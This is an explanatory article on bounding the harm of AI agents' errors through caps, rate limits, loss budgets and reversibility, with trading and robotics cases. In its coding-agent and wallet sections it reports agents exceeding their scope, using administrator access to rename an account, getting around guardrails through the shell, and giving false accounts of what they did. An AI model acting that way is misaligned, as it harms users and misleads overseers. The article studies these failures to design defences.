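# Designing AI agents' action spaces so that mistakes have bounded consequences

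## What a slip is and what it means to bound its harm

An AI agent is a model, usually a large language model, that pursues a task by choosing actions and seeing their results. Agents now pay invoices, edit databases, answer customers and move robot arms, and some of their actions will be wrong. Better training makes errors rarer but has not eliminated them. Designers therefore also shape the set of actions available to an agent so that one wrong action, or a run of them, can do only limited harm. Engineers used this approach to human error long before AI agents existed, and part of the vocabulary comes from that work.

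### A shop's agent

An online shop might have a customer-service agent that can issue refunds, change prices and delete records. When a customer reports a broken mug, the agent looks up the order and requests a refund of $18.00. The refund request is a tool call, which is a single request to run a named operation with given arguments, here the order number and the amount.

To move the money, the agent sends a tool call to a harness, the program that carries out the agent's calls or refuses them. *SkVM* (2026), a paper on running the same agent skills across different models, places the harness between the model and its operating environment, where it registers the available tools and dispatches the calls. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) instead counts the harness as part of the agent. For safety, it helps to distinguish the agent from the harness, because the error arises in the model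 and the harness can enforce a limit.

An agent's action space is the set of all actions it can take, with all their permitted arguments. If two shops give their agents the same refund tool but only one caps refunds at $200, the agents have different action spaces. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's technology regulator, IMDA, separates the action space from autonomy, the degree to which an agent decides for itself how to reach its goal. A shop can leave its agent entirely free to judge who deserves a refund and still rule out any refund above $200. The separation matters because, as *How are AI agents used?* (2026) argues from a study of 177,000 agent tools, the tendency to misbehave comes from the underlying model, but the tools determine whether it leads to harm.

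### Slips and mistakes

Psychologists who study human error distinguish failures of execution from failures of planning. Norman (1981), in *Categorization of Action Slips*, examined roughly 1,000 incidents and defined a slip as the performance of an action that the person did not intend. One driver, after stopping the car, meant to unbuckle the seat belt but unbuckled a watchband. Norman set aside errors in choosing a goal or reaching a decision. James Reason, in *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, calls those errors mistakes, because the action goes as planned but the plan was inadequate. In Reason's example, a physician who writes 5 milligrams instead of 0.5 on a prescription has slipped, while one who applies the wrong formula when adjusting a kidney patient's dose has made a mistake.

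The shop's agent makes a slip if it loses the decimal point and refunds $1,800 for the $18.00 mug. It makes a mistake if it misreads the returns policy, concludes that every late parcel earns a full refund, and issues those refunds accurately. It might also overreach, which means going beyond what the user asked for, by deleting the account of a customer who wanted only a refund. Overreach can come from a bad plan or from an error in carrying out a good one.

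Studies of failed agent runs find both kinds of error, though the boundary between them is less clear than in the psychology. In *AgentRx*, Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026) ran an agent much like the shop's on 115 tasks and examined the 39 it failed. The agent cancelled, returned and exchanged orders for simulated customers. In eight of the failures, the decisive error was a departure from instructions or from a correct plan. In six, the agent had formed the wrong plan. Most of the others came from misread tool output or missing information. The model was GPT-4o, from 2024, so the proportions are out of date. Still, a malformed call was not the decisive error in any of the 39, so a harness that checked only whether calls were well formed would have caught none of the decisive errors.

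The nearest equivalent to Norman's slip is action mismatch, where an agent's action contradicts its own preceding reasoning. *Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses this category and also shows that categories of failure are hard to tell apart, even afterwards with the full record. GPT-5.1, the best of the models tested without special tooling, attributed failures with 18% accuracy. The researchers' own diagnostic system reached at most 54% on failures they had injected themselves.

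The main argument for bounding consequences is that a bound works without identifying the cause of an error. A safeguard that has to recognise the kind of error will often get it wrong, whereas a $200 cap blocks an $1,800 refund whether the cause was a lost decimal point, a misread policy or a fraudster's hidden instructions in an email. *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, from the security organisation OWASP, likewise treats damaging actions as a design flaw "regardless of what is causing the LLM to malfunction". Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) had already set out the principle of least privilege, under which every program and user should have only the privileges the job requires. The principle's primary purpose is to limit the damage from "an accident or error", according to the passage reproduced in Shostack + Friends' *Star Wars and the Principle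 of Least Privilege* (2005). Reason (2000) made a similar case in medicine for building defences into the conditions of work instead of blaming individuals for forgetfulness.

The cause of an error still matters for detection. Mistakes are harder to detect than slips and can pass unnoticed for long periods, as Reason observes in a passage quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation. An $1,800 refund for a mug looks odd at once, but a hundred correctly calculated refunds under a misread policy can look like a normal rise in volume. If the agent stops only when a person notices the error, a mistake will usually continue for longer than a slip.

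### The basic inequality

Suppose that no single action can do more than *h* of harm, and that the agent takes *N* actions before someone or something stops it. Then:

total harm ≤ *h* × *N*

If each refund is capped at $200 and the agent can issue at most 25 before it is stopped, the shop can lose at most $5,000. It would lose that much only if all 25 refunds were wrong and each was for the full $200. The limit of 25 includes correct refunds because the harness can't distinguish them from wrong ones.

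Both factors have to be finite. A $200 cap with no stop lets an agent that issues one refund a second pay out $720,000 in an hour, and 25 refunds with no cap on their size could cost any amount. The stop can be a person who notices the mistake or a counter in the harness. With a person, *N* under a rate limit depends on the permitted rate and how long noticing takes. A counter has to count each action before it runs. If it counts refunds only after they go through, ten simultaneous calls could all pass on a count of 24, and the shop would pay 34 refunds, worth up to $6,800. *Bounded Agents* (2026), a formal scheme for agents that delegate work to other agents, accordingly counts each action against the agent's budget before it executes.

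None of this requires estimating how likely a mistake is. The alternative is to estimate average harm, which does require a probability and usually gives a far smaller figure. If one refund in a hundred is wrong and each wrong one costs $200, the shop should expect to lose $50 over 25 refunds. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) point out in *CASEL*, a simulation study of how closely to check each tool call, that summing probability times consequence gives the correct average even when errors depend on one another. But the average doesn't show whether errors come in clusters. A slip typically spoils one refund, while a misread policy can spoil all 25, so the shop may lose nothing for months and then $5,000 in an afternoon.

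The probabilities are also hard to estimate. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) uses a formula from credit risk that multiplies the probability of a harmful action by its severity and its reach. It acknowledges that the record for estimating that probability is limited and changing, because harmful actions are rare and attackers try to make past rates a poor guide. The average harm is useful for deciding whether the agent is worth running at all, while the bound is useful for judging whether the shop could survive the worst case.

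### Three assumptions, and how each fails

The inequality holds only if the total harm is the sum of the individual harms, every way of causing the effect has a cap, and capping the action also caps the harm. Each of these conditions can fail in the shop.

Harms add up when several wrong actions together do no more damage than the sum of what each would do alone. But some actions do more damage in combination. Deleting an order record does no lasting harm if a backup exists, but deleting both loses the order, even though deleting the backup alone would also have been harmless. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) calls such actions "individually safe but collectively dangerous". One error can also cause others, as in IMDA's example of a hallucinated inventory figure that leads later steps to order far too much stock. In these cases, capping the harm of each action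 does not bound the total. The shop has to prevent the combination, for instance by keeping backups out of the agent's action space.

Capping refunds does not help much if the shop can lose money in other ways. The agent can also change prices, and if it sets a $900 laptop to $9, the shop gets $891 too little from every sale, without any refund. The more general a tool is, the more ways there are around a cap. OWASP advises against giving an agent a tool that runs any shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system) when the job is only to write a file, because the agent could then run every other command too. An agent that operates a computer through its screen and keyboard is even harder to cap, since it can do almost anything a person at that computer could.

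Limiting the size of an action may also fail to limit its harm, because a harness can cap only what it can measure, such as dollars, rows or bytes. Say the shop sells food and limits each deletion to one kilobyte. If the agent deletes the line "contains nuts" from a product's record, it removes only 13 bytes but could kill a customer. Norman recorded a milder case in an experimental text editor, where typing the word "edit" while the program was waiting for a command destroyed the entire manuscript, and then the ability to undo the damage. Reason draws the general lesson that an error's consequences depend much more on the circumstances than on the psychology of the error. Switching on the kettle instead of the toaster is mildly embarrassing, but wrongly operating a control at Chernobyl was a necessary part of the chain of events that led to the explosion.

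These conditions still apply when the designer works with averages. Zhang and colleagues prove that a running budget also bounds expected harm, but only if the amount counted against it for each step is a true upper limit on that step's expected harm. A well-calibrated best guess is not enough, because it will sometimes be too low. Their budget also does not count any harm that remains in actions the system sent for checking instead of running directly.

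### The devices and their price

Each design measure lowers *h*, lowers *N*, or protects one of the assumptions. Listing the actions and the worst each can do gives a value for *h* and shows which routes to harm have no cap. Barrett, Joyner and colleagues, in *Design for Least Privilege*, suggest that engineers at any company start by asking what is the worst mistake a well-meaning person with their access could make. The choice between an absolute command ("set the price to 20") and a relative one ("raise the price by 1") affects what happens when the agent misjudges the current price or sends the same call twice. A cap on the size of an action lowers *h* directly. A safety filter, common on robots, makes the cap depend on the situation by changing a proposed action only as much as needed to keep the machine within safe states. Rate limits restrict how much an agent can do in a given time,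 and loss budgets restrict how much it can lose in total. A confirmation threshold makes riskier or larger actions wait for approval. Staging keeps changes out of the real system until someone accepts them, and undoing reverses changes already made. Whether any of these limits holds when the agent makes a mistake depends on enforcement and testing.

Each device can be judged by how much harm it prevents and by how much useful work it prevents or delays. With a $200 cap, the shop's agent cannot fully refund a faulty $350 coat. If the agent must stop after 25 refunds, a day with 60 valid claims leaves 35 customers waiting. Devices that prevent similar amounts of harm can differ in how much work they hold up. In the simulation by Zhang and colleagues, two ways of choosing which actions to check left almost the same average harm (0.120 and 0.123 on their scale), but one sent 12.6% of actions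 to a person for approval and the other 8.7%. The simulation assumes how well each kind of check works, so it compares rules for deciding what to check and does not predict results in a real shop.

Much of the experience with such limits comes from robots and trading systems, which were acting faster than people could supervise them long before language models could call tools. Robots are informative because a physical limit on speed or force is tested in real use thousands of times a day, and trading because its slips can be enormous and leave records. In 2022, for example, a Citigroup trader entered an order far larger than intended.

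Neither carries over completely. A robot's actions are mostly continuous quantities, so a slightly smaller movement usually has a slightly smaller effect, and a controller can often replace an excessive command with the nearest safe one. Deleting the wrong customer's record has no nearest safe version. Trading losses are measured in money, so they are easy to add up and compare with a budget. The same is true of the shop's refunds, but someone has to decide how bad a deleted record or a missing allergy warning is before anyone can put a number on *h* for it.

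## Listing the actions and working out the worst each can do

To put a value on *h*, the most harm that one action can do, a designer first lists each tool with the arguments it takes and the values that the harness accepts for them. For each tool, the designer then works out what would happen if the agent sent the worst of those values, without yet considering how likely that is.

For the online shop's agent, with the $200 cap on refunds as the only limit so far, the list might look like this:

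| Tool and arguments | Worst call the harness accepts | Harm | Can the shop undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up order (order number) | Another customer's order | A stranger's address enters the conversation | No, once the customer has seen it |
| Issue refund (order number, amount) | $200 on an order with nothing wrong | $200 | Only if the customer pays it back |
| Set price (product, new price) | $0 for the $900 laptop | $900 for each laptop sold | The price, yes; the sales, perhaps not |
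| Delete record (record number) | An order placed since the last backup | A lost order | No |
| Email customer (address, text) | A promise the shop cannot keep | Hard to price | No |

The refund tool is the only action on the list with a firm dollar limit, although it looks like the dangerous one because it pays out money. If the shop has 20 laptops in stock and the agent sets their price to zero, a single tool call can cost $18,000, or 90 times the largest refund.

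The worst outcome is much harder to work out for some tools than for others. *How are AI agents used?* sorts tools by whether they read data, reason about it or act on the world, and by whether their purpose is narrow or general. A tool that sends cryptocurrency is narrow, and its worst call, sending the whole balance to the wrong person, is easy to identify. With a general tool, such as one that operates a computer through mouse clicks, the worst call depends as much on the logged-in account as on the tool.

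*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which an agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent was logged into the company chat as an administrator. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and waited for a reply for the remaining 81 turns. Of its 98 actions, only the renaming and the misdirected message changed anything outside the agent. Asking a colleague a question doesn't require renaming accounts, and a list of possible actions made beforehand would have shown that the administrator login allowed it.

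Designers can borrow a more systematic set of questions from System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method that safety engineers use for aircraft and self-driving cars. For each action, the analyst asks what harm follows if the controller does not take it, takes it, takes it too early or too late, or stops too soon or carries on too long. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) applies these questions to the commands engineers use to control an AI model. For example, shutting the model down is hazardous if the model has already refused several commands by then, or if it was working normally. In the shop, the questions about timing reveal refunds issued before the parcel has come back and sale prices left in place for a week after the sale. The question about missing actions reveals customers who never get the refund they are owed. A cap on refunds does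 not prevent this and may make it happen more often.

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (2026) combines STPA with rules on which data may pass between tools. It gives a good reason to list read-only tools too. A tool's output usually goes into the model's context, the text on which the model bases its next step, and can influence everything the agent does afterwards. If the shop's agent reads customers' emails, a misleading email can lead it to make the worst call on any other line of the list.

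### Sorting by what can be undone

The last column of the list matters because the full harm of an error remains unless the error can be reversed, in which case the only loss is the time that takes. Most of what agents do seems to be reversible. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 tool calls by its customers' agents and judged 0.8% of them, about 8,000, to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If that is roughly right, most lists have few enough irreversible actions for a designer to consider them one at a time.

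The estimate is rough, though. Anthropic's own model, Claude, classified the calls, and some of the actions may have been simulated. Nearly half the calls came from software engineering, where programmers routinely keep earlier versions of their files. Anthropic also had to judge each call in isolation, which misses combinations such as deleting a record and then its backup.

A plain "yes" in the column can mislead too. The shop can restore the laptop's price in a second, but it may have to honour the orders that came in meanwhile. The column is more useful if it records who would undo the action, how long that would take, and when it would stop being possible. For example, if only last night's backup contains a deleted record, the record can be recovered until tonight's backup overwrites it.

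### Setting a loss budget

After listing the actions, the designer can set a loss budget, which is the largest total loss the owner will accept before the agent must stop. The designer should base this budget on what the owner can afford, then set each tool's limits to fit within it. Suppose the shop's owner will accept a loss of $5,000 a day. Fifteen refunds of up to $200 each could use $3,000 of that. If the agent may also change one price a day by at most 10%, the worst it can do is take $90 off each of the 20 laptops, for a loss of $1,800. Together, the refunds and the price change could cost $4,800, which is within the budget.

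The same owner might prefer to allow 25 refunds a day. That would use the whole $5,000, so the agent could not change any prices. An owner who sets a separate limit for each tool, without adding them up, won't see this choice.

Deleted records and rash emails can't be added to the total until someone assigns them a dollar value. The owner might count a lost order as $300, for example. If nobody will name a figure, removing the tool or having a person approve each use is safer than leaving the entry blank, because a blank counts as zero in the total.

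Financial regulators require something close to this. Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority supervises banks and large investment firms. A rule in its *Final Notice* (2024) against Citigroup requires firms that trade by algorithm to subject their systems to appropriate trading thresholds and limits and to prevent those systems from sending erroneous orders. The rule limits orders rather than losses, so it is not quite a loss budget, but it does require firms to set the limits before trading starts.

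### What coding agents have damaged

The largest collection of cases for checking such a list comes from coding agents, which write and run programs on a user's own computer. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gathered 290 public reports of agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026, covering 13 harnesses. Most came from GitHub, and the rest from social media, product forums, blogs and a national database of security flaws. The researchers excluded duplicates and cases where the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action. They labelled 100 reports by hand, had an AI agent label all 290, and then reviewed the agent's labels.

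Of the 290 reports, 158 describe confirmed harm, 49 demonstrate an attack, and 83 point out a weakness that had not yet caused harm. Among the 207 reports in the first two groups, the most common kind of damage was overwriting (44%), followed by deletion (39%) and leaks of secrets such as passwords and access keys (17%). In 42% of these reports, the harm reached beyond the project the agent was working on, into system files, personal documents or credentials.

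Where the outcome was known, 40% of the cases were unrecoverable, with everything affected lost in 23% and part of it lost in 17%. Another 29% took substantial effort to repair, and 31% were easy to fix. In 68% of the reports that recorded the agent's reaction, it carried on as though nothing had gone wrong, and in another 11% it gave a false account of what had happened. Most users (83%) noticed the problem at once.

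The researchers traced 130 of the 290 reports to an action by the model that did not match what the user wanted. A report can have several causes, so the counts within that group overlap:

- In 76 reports the agent pursued the wrong goal, for instance by deleting files that the user had asked it to archive.
- In 50 it had the right goal but the wrong scope. One agent, told to delete only the files it had created, deleted all of the project's code. This is overreach.
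- In 27 it used a tool incorrectly. One agent tried to delete a file whose name was a single tilde, which is also the shorthand for the user's home directory, and deleted the home directory.

Only the 27 cases of incorrect tool use, about a fifth of the wrong actions and 9% of all the reports, clearly resemble slips in the strict sense. A few of the wrong-goal cases may have been slips too, but too few to change these proportions much. Wang and colleagues found much the same in quite different material, 95 failed runs by teams of agents that mostly answered research questions. An AI model read each run in full and traced 71 of the failures to the agents' goals, plans or beliefs about the task, and 10 to the exchange of commands and results between the agents and their tools.

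Slips are rare in these collections, but they aren't mild. A misplaced quotation mark in one command wiped an entire drive.

Public reports can't show how often any of this happens, because nobody knows how many sessions ended without trouble. Claude Code appears in 97 of the reports and Gemini in 32, but this may only reflect how many people use each. The 40% is probably too high as an estimate for all accidents, since someone who restores a file in ten seconds has little reason to write about it. However, leaks that victims never notice also go unreported, which biases the estimate downward. The 40% is compatible with Anthropic's 0.8% because Anthropic counted ordinary actions, nearly all of which presumably went well, while Zhong and colleagues counted harm that somebody thought worth reporting.

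The study is more useful on why existing protections failed. Guardrails, the checks that a harness applies before or while it runs an action, fell short in 147 of the 290 reports. In 77 of those, the agent got around a rule through the shell. For example, if a harness blocks its file-reading tool from opening a file, the agent can still print that file with a shell command. In 52 reports, the harness checked shell commands, but only by their wording. Blocking the usual delete command leaves several others that delete files, and an approved command can do damage when run with unusual arguments. In 41 reports, the problem was a sandbox, an enclosure that restricts which files a program can reach. Some sandboxes blocked legitimate work, so users switched them off, and others left valuable files within reach.

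An agent with a shell can cause the same effect with many commands, so the list has to name effects, such as "deletes a file in the home directory", rather than commands. Something below the level of the command has to control those effects. Zhong and colleagues built a filesystem, YoloFS, on this principle.

The reports also show that users sometimes turn off limits that get in the way of their work. Fixed rules that were too loose or too tight for the task contributed to the problems in 130 reports. One user switched off delete protection so that an agent could clear out duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. In another 80 reports, the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session.

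### A wallet that grew

A worst case can change after the designer has worked it out. In February 2026 the developer Nik Pash gave an agent called Lobstar Wilde a social media account and a wallet holding $50,000 in the cryptocurrency Solana. Strangers then created a token named after the agent and sent the agent 5% of the supply, about 52 million tokens. The agent began buying a few hundred dollars' worth of the token at a time and giving it to people who begged online. On 22 February a user asked for 4 Solana, around $320, to treat an uncle's tetanus, and the agent sent its entire holding of the token.

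*My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, the post-mortem by Pash (pashpashpash), attributes the error to lost state. The agent's session had crashed that morning because a tool name exceeded 200 characters, and Pash had to start a new one. The agent reread its old transcripts and picked up the habit of giving tokens away, but it had no record of the 52 million tokens it already owned. It bought about $300 worth, checked its balance only afterwards, and assumed the whole balance came from that purchase.

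HodlFM (2026) reported a rival explanation that circulated within hours. A user called Branch thought the agent had meant to send 52,439 tokens but sent a thousand times as many because it misread the number of decimal places. At that day's price, the smaller amount was worth about $440, only roughly the $320 the beggar had asked for. If Branch was right, it was also a coincidence that the mistaken amount matched the agent's entire balance, whereas Pash's account explains the match. Pash also had access to the agent's records, but he had an interest in how the story looked. Some traders suspected a publicity stunt, but no public evidence confirms that.

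Pash's account describes a mistake, because the agent made the transfer as planned but acted on a false belief, while Branch's describes a slip. A hard limit of $500 per transfer, which the agent could not override, would have stopped the transfer in either case.

The size of the loss depends on the price used to measure it. At the market price, the tokens were worth about $441,000. The recipient sold them all within about fifteen minutes for around $40,000, or 9% of that value, according to SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed*, probably because there were too few buyers for so many tokens at once. The attention then pushed the price up, and the same tokens were soon worth almost $550,000 on paper. A harness that compares a transfer with a loss budget has to use one of these figures. The market price is the easiest to look up, and here it gave a more cautious estimate of the loss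 than the sale value.

The most the agent could lose was whatever its wallet held, because the harness did not cap transfers at the $50,000 that Pash put in. Once strangers could add to the wallet, the worst permitted transfer rose almost ninefold without any change to the agent or its tools. A cap set as a fixed amount would have prevented that increase.

### Citigroup's order, layer by layer

Citigroup's accident of 2 May 2022 involved a person rather than an AI agent, but it is unusually well documented and shows what each of several limits contributed when a very large mistake reached them in turn. Most of the figures come from the *Final Notice* (2024) of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates conduct in Britain's financial markets.

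That morning a trader in London wanted to sell $58 million worth of European shares. The order form had one field for the value of the sale and another for the number of units of a share index. The trader typed 58 million into the second field. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the form produced orders in 349 different shares worth $444 billion in total.

The trader checked a field that normally showed the value of the whole basket. The price feed it depended on was down, so the software had substituted a price of −1, and the field showed −58,000,000. The trader was looking for 58 million and didn't consult other fields that showed the true value.

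From there the order met these layers:

| Layer | Value reaching it | Value held back | Share of the $444bn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard limits on each share order | $444bn | $248bn | 56% |
| Soft limits | $196bn | none | 0% |
| Final confirmation box | $196bn | none | 0% |
| Orders rejected for missing data or closed markets | $196bn | $7bn | 1.6% |
| Automatic suspensions during trading | $189bn | $163bn | 37% |
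| Slicing over the day, then cancellation | $26bn | $24.6bn | 5.5% |
| Sold | | $1.4bn got through | 0.3% |

The hard limits refused any single order above $2 billion or 200 million shares, and they stopped 58 of the 349 orders. The soft limits, which produce warnings that the trader can override, stopped none. A single box listed 711 messages from both kinds of limit, with only 18 visible without scrolling. By the Prudential Regulation Authority's count, 65 of the messages came from hard limits and the rest from soft ones. A soft limit of $100 million on the whole basket did trigger, but because of the missing price, it displayed only a message that the total could not be found. The trader overrode the warnings without reading to the end, then clicked "OK" on a last box that showed the correct total of about $196 billion, more than 3,000 times the intended sale.

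The next $7 billion dropped out because some markets had closed for the holiday and some data was missing, not because of any check on size.

The remaining $189 billion went to an algorithm that cuts large orders into small pieces and sells them over the rest of the day. During the selling, four automatic controls suspended 242 of the 284 orders, mostly because the system was sending messages too fast. A control that reacted to falling prices caught only eight orders, worth $2.4 billion. Citigroup had loosened that control's trigger from a 5% price move to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, and had not reviewed it since.

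The table understates what slicing contributed. It credits slicing with 5.5% only because it subtracts the suspensions' share first, but the suspensions depended on slicing. They relied on monitoring the sale as it progressed, and there would have been far less time to trigger them if all $189 billion had reached the exchanges at once. The hard limits get the largest share partly because they came first. The suspensions held back 86% of the value that reached them.

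Slicing the order also gave the trader time to notice the mistake. At 09:07 the trader saw an unexpected position on a risk screen, and after several attempts cancelled the order at 09:10:30, just under 14 minutes after selling began. Selling averaged about $100 million a minute, so around $350 million was sold in the three and a half minutes between noticing and cancelling. The two monitoring teams did not raise the alarm in time. One failed to escalate 284 alerts, and the other did not send an email until 09:31.

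Citigroup lost $48 million, or 3.4% of the value sold. It also paid the two regulators fines totalling £61.6 million. An index of European shares outside Britain fell by just over 4% within five minutes of the first sales, so other investors may also have lost money. A loss budget that covers only the firm's own money would leave out those losses.

London had no hard limit on the value of the whole basket. Citigroup's New York desk had had one since 2013, and at the time of the accident it was $4 billion. The erroneous basket was 111 times that size. The same limit in London would have cancelled every order in the basket before any reached the market, so the firm would have sold nothing and lost nothing. It would probably have blocked few useful trades, since New York had worked with it for nine years and $4 billion is 69 times what the London trader wanted to sell.

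Citigroup could have found the gap with one multiplication. It limited each order to $2 billion but set no limit on the total, so a basket of 349 stocks could be worth up to $698 billion, on a desk where a trader might be selling $58 million. After the accident Citigroup cut the limit per order to $250 million, which on its own would still have allowed a basket of $87 billion. The following week it added a $4 billion limit on the total, which reduced the worst case far more.

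Even a $4 billion limit allows an expensive mistake. Typing a dollar amount into the units field multiplies it by about 7,684, so a trader who meant to sell $500,000 would create a basket worth $3.8 billion, which is under the limit. If all of it were sold at the same 3.4% loss, the firm would lose about $130 million, well over twice what it actually lost. The loss could be higher, because a sale that large would probably push prices down further than the $1.4 billion sale did. A designer who limits the size of an order therefore still has to work out how much an order of that size could cost.

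Citigroup did keep an inventory of its trading controls and reviewed it every year. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority, an outside review in 2022 found that the inventory gave the wrong value for one limit on order size. It also left out the controls in the London order system that compared an order with a share's normal trading volume or checked its price. One of those, a hard limit at 95% of a day's normal volume, applied to orders sent straight to the exchanges but not to those sent through the slicing algorithm. The FCA concluded that this limit too would have cancelled every order in the basket if it had covered both routes.

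## Choosing between absolute and relative commands

The shop's price tool takes a product and a new price. "Set the laptop to $880" is an absolute command because it specifies the final state. The designer could instead build a tool that takes relative commands, such as "lower the laptop by $20", which specify a change from the present state. A robot's controller can likewise accept "move the elbow to 40 degrees" or "bend the elbow 10 degrees further", and an agent can change a file by rewriting the whole file or replacing one passage.

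Relative commands seem safer because they usually contain smaller numbers. Suppose an agent means to cut the price of a $900 laptop to $880. If it drops the last digit of the absolute command, the laptop goes on sale for $88, or $792 too little. If it adds a zero to the relative command, it takes off $200 instead of $20, and the laptop goes on sale for $700, or $180 too little.

The relative form also helps when the agent is wrong about the current state. An agent that misreads the laptop's price as $600 and wants to take off $10 might set the price to $590. Lowering the price by $10 would instead produce the correct price of $890. The absolute form is better when the goal is a specific final state. If the shop has advertised a price of $880 and a manager has already entered it, "set the price to $880" changes nothing, while "lower the price by $20" produces $860.

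### Where the bound comes from

These differences affect how bad a typical error is, but they don't limit the worst one. The relative command "change the price by minus 100%" makes the laptop free, just as the absolute command "set the price to $0" does.

The limit comes from capping the size of the step. The harness can check a relative command directly against the shop's 10% limit on price changes. For an absolute command, it subtracts the current price from the target and applies the same test. Either way, one call can move the $900 laptop only to a price between $810 and $990. In general, if the current value is *x* and the cap is *d*, both forms can reach all and only the values from *x* − *d* to *x* + *d*.

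For this to work with absolute commands, the harness has to read the current price itself when it carries out the call. If it relied on the agent's figure, the agent that believed the laptop cost $600 could set the price to $590, and the harness would count that as a $10 change.

Even with caps, the two forms differ in whether they expose a false belief. When that agent sends "set the price to $590", the harness rejects the command because the target is $310 from the current price, and the rejection is a sign that something is wrong. The harness accepts "lower the price by $10", which does little harm, but the agent still believes that the laptop costs $590 and may tell a customer so.

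Neither absolute nor relative commands limit the total effect of repeated errors. Ten successive cuts of 10% lower the laptop's price to $314, whether the agent sends ten percentages or ten new prices. A minimum price of $700 would block the third cut and every later one. The harness can enforce that minimum on relative commands too, by calculating the resulting price before it acts.

The same reasoning applies to files. *SWE-Edit* (Zhang, Pei and colleagues, 2026) presents an editor that changes code by searching for a passage and replacing it. Its instructions treat an empty search text as a request to rewrite the whole file. If the model left out the search text by mistake, it would replace the entire file with one passage. Conversely, a harness can make whole-file rewriting fairly safe by rejecting any new version that differs from the old one by more than, say, 20 lines.

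### The largest robot comparison

The choice of form can still affect how often an agent makes mistakes. Feng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test on robots, reported in *Demystifying Action Space Design for Robotic Manipulation Policies*. They trained more than 500 models to imitate human demonstrations and ran them more than 13,000 times on real robot arms. The tasks were touching a cube, picking up a cup, putting a cup on a plate, and using two arms to put a cube in a bowl. To make the trials comparable, they divided the workspace into a grid of 36 squares and spread the objects' starting positions evenly across it.

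The researchers compared absolute and relative commands under two kinds of control. With end-effector control, the model specifies where the gripper should be, and with joint control it specifies the angles of the arm's joints. They also used two types of policy (the trained model that chooses the movements). A regression policy predicts a single movement, while a flow-matching policy learns the range of movements a person might make and generates one of them.

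The scores below measure task progress from 0 to 100. The one-arm scores are averages over three tasks, and the simulation scores are averages over ten others.

| Policy and control | One arm, absolute | One arm, relative | Two arms, absolute | Two arms, relative | Simulation, absolute | Simulation, relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression, end-effector | 69.0 | 89.6 | 63.7 | 67.0 | 26.7 | 33.3 |
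| Regression, joint | 77.3 | 88.0 | 51.6 | 69.6 | 40.0 | 46.3 |
| Flow matching, end-effector | 74.0 | 91.4 | 64.6 | 75.3 | 26.0 | 37.0 |
| Flow matching, joint | 85.0 | 95.9 | 74.7 | 74.6 | 32.3 | 48.0 |

Relative commands did better in eleven of the twelve comparisons and tied in the other. Feng and colleagues suggest that it is easier for a model to learn a short displacement from the arm's current position than to work out a position in the whole workspace from a camera image.

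They conclude that relative commands are consistently better, but their results on the two-armed task are more mixed. When they doubled the demonstrations from 250 to 500, the flow-matching policy with end-effector control scored 78.3 with absolute commands and 71.7 with relative ones. Absolute commands also scored higher when they trained that policy for longer on the original 250 demonstrations, at one point by 81.5 to 70.7.

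The two forms also differed in how often the model received new camera images. It received them after every 30 relative commands, about one second of movement, but after every 60 absolute commands. Each form had performed best at its own length in earlier trials, so the table compares the best version of each. Some of the difference in results may come from the relative policies getting new images twice as often.

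The study measured task progress rather than damage, which is its main limitation for the purpose of bounding harm. In the cup-and-plate task, a robot scored 50 for touching the cup, 75 for picking it up without getting it onto the plate, and 100 for success. A robot that knocked the cup off the table would get the same 50 as one that touched it gently and stopped. The results suggest that a robot using relative commands fails less often, at least with one arm, but they don't show whether its failures do less harm.

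### How errors build up in a sequence

Many robot policies predict a short sequence of movements, called a chunk, from a single observation of the scene. If the commands are relative, the designer has to choose the starting point for each increment. A step-wise increment starts from the position that the previous step was supposed to reach. A chunk-wise increment starts from the robot's position at the beginning of the chunk. To move a gripper 300 millimetres in 30 equal steps, a step-wise policy would predict 10, 10, 10 and so on, while a chunk-wise policy would predict 10, 20, 30, up to 300.

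If *s* is the starting position and *z*ᵢ is the model's prediction for step *i*, then the position after step *i* is:

step-wise: *s* + *z*₁ + *z*₂ + … + *z*ᵢ

chunk-wise: *s* + *z*ᵢ

Now suppose that each prediction is wrong by a small amount, *e*ᵢ. The step-wise position is wrong by *e*₁ + *e*₂ + … + *e*ᵢ, because it contains every earlier prediction. The chunk-wise position is wrong only by *e*ᵢ. If all the predictions are 1 millimetre too long, the gripper's error grows like this:

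| Step | Step-wise, errors all in one direction | Step-wise, typical size if errors are random | Chunk-wise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 mm | 1 mm | 1 mm |
| 10 | 10 mm | 3.2 mm | 1 mm |
| 30 | 30 mm | 5.5 mm | 1 mm |

Random errors partly cancel, so their total grows with the square root of the number of steps. A consistent bias, which a slightly misaligned camera might cause, for example, adds error in proportion to the number of steps.

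Feng and colleagues prove a version of this for the whole chunk. They define the overall error as the square root of the sum of the squared errors at each step. For a chunk of *k* steps, step-wise addition can multiply the overall error in the predictions by up to about (2*k* + 1)/π, which is 19.4 for 30 steps and 38.5 for 60. For chunk-wise increments and absolute commands, the multiplier is always 1.

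The proof assumes that predictions are equally accurate in both forms. This favors the chunk-wise form, because its later increments are larger and the model has to predict them from an image that will be nearly a second old when the robot reaches them. In the trials, the chunk-wise form still did better on all three one-arm tasks, by more than 10% on average.

All the relative scores in the earlier table come from chunk-wise increments. Within each chunk, these behave much like absolute commands, since each one specifies a position measured from the same fixed point. The most successful form therefore reset its reference point to the robot's position about once a second and was effectively absolute in between.

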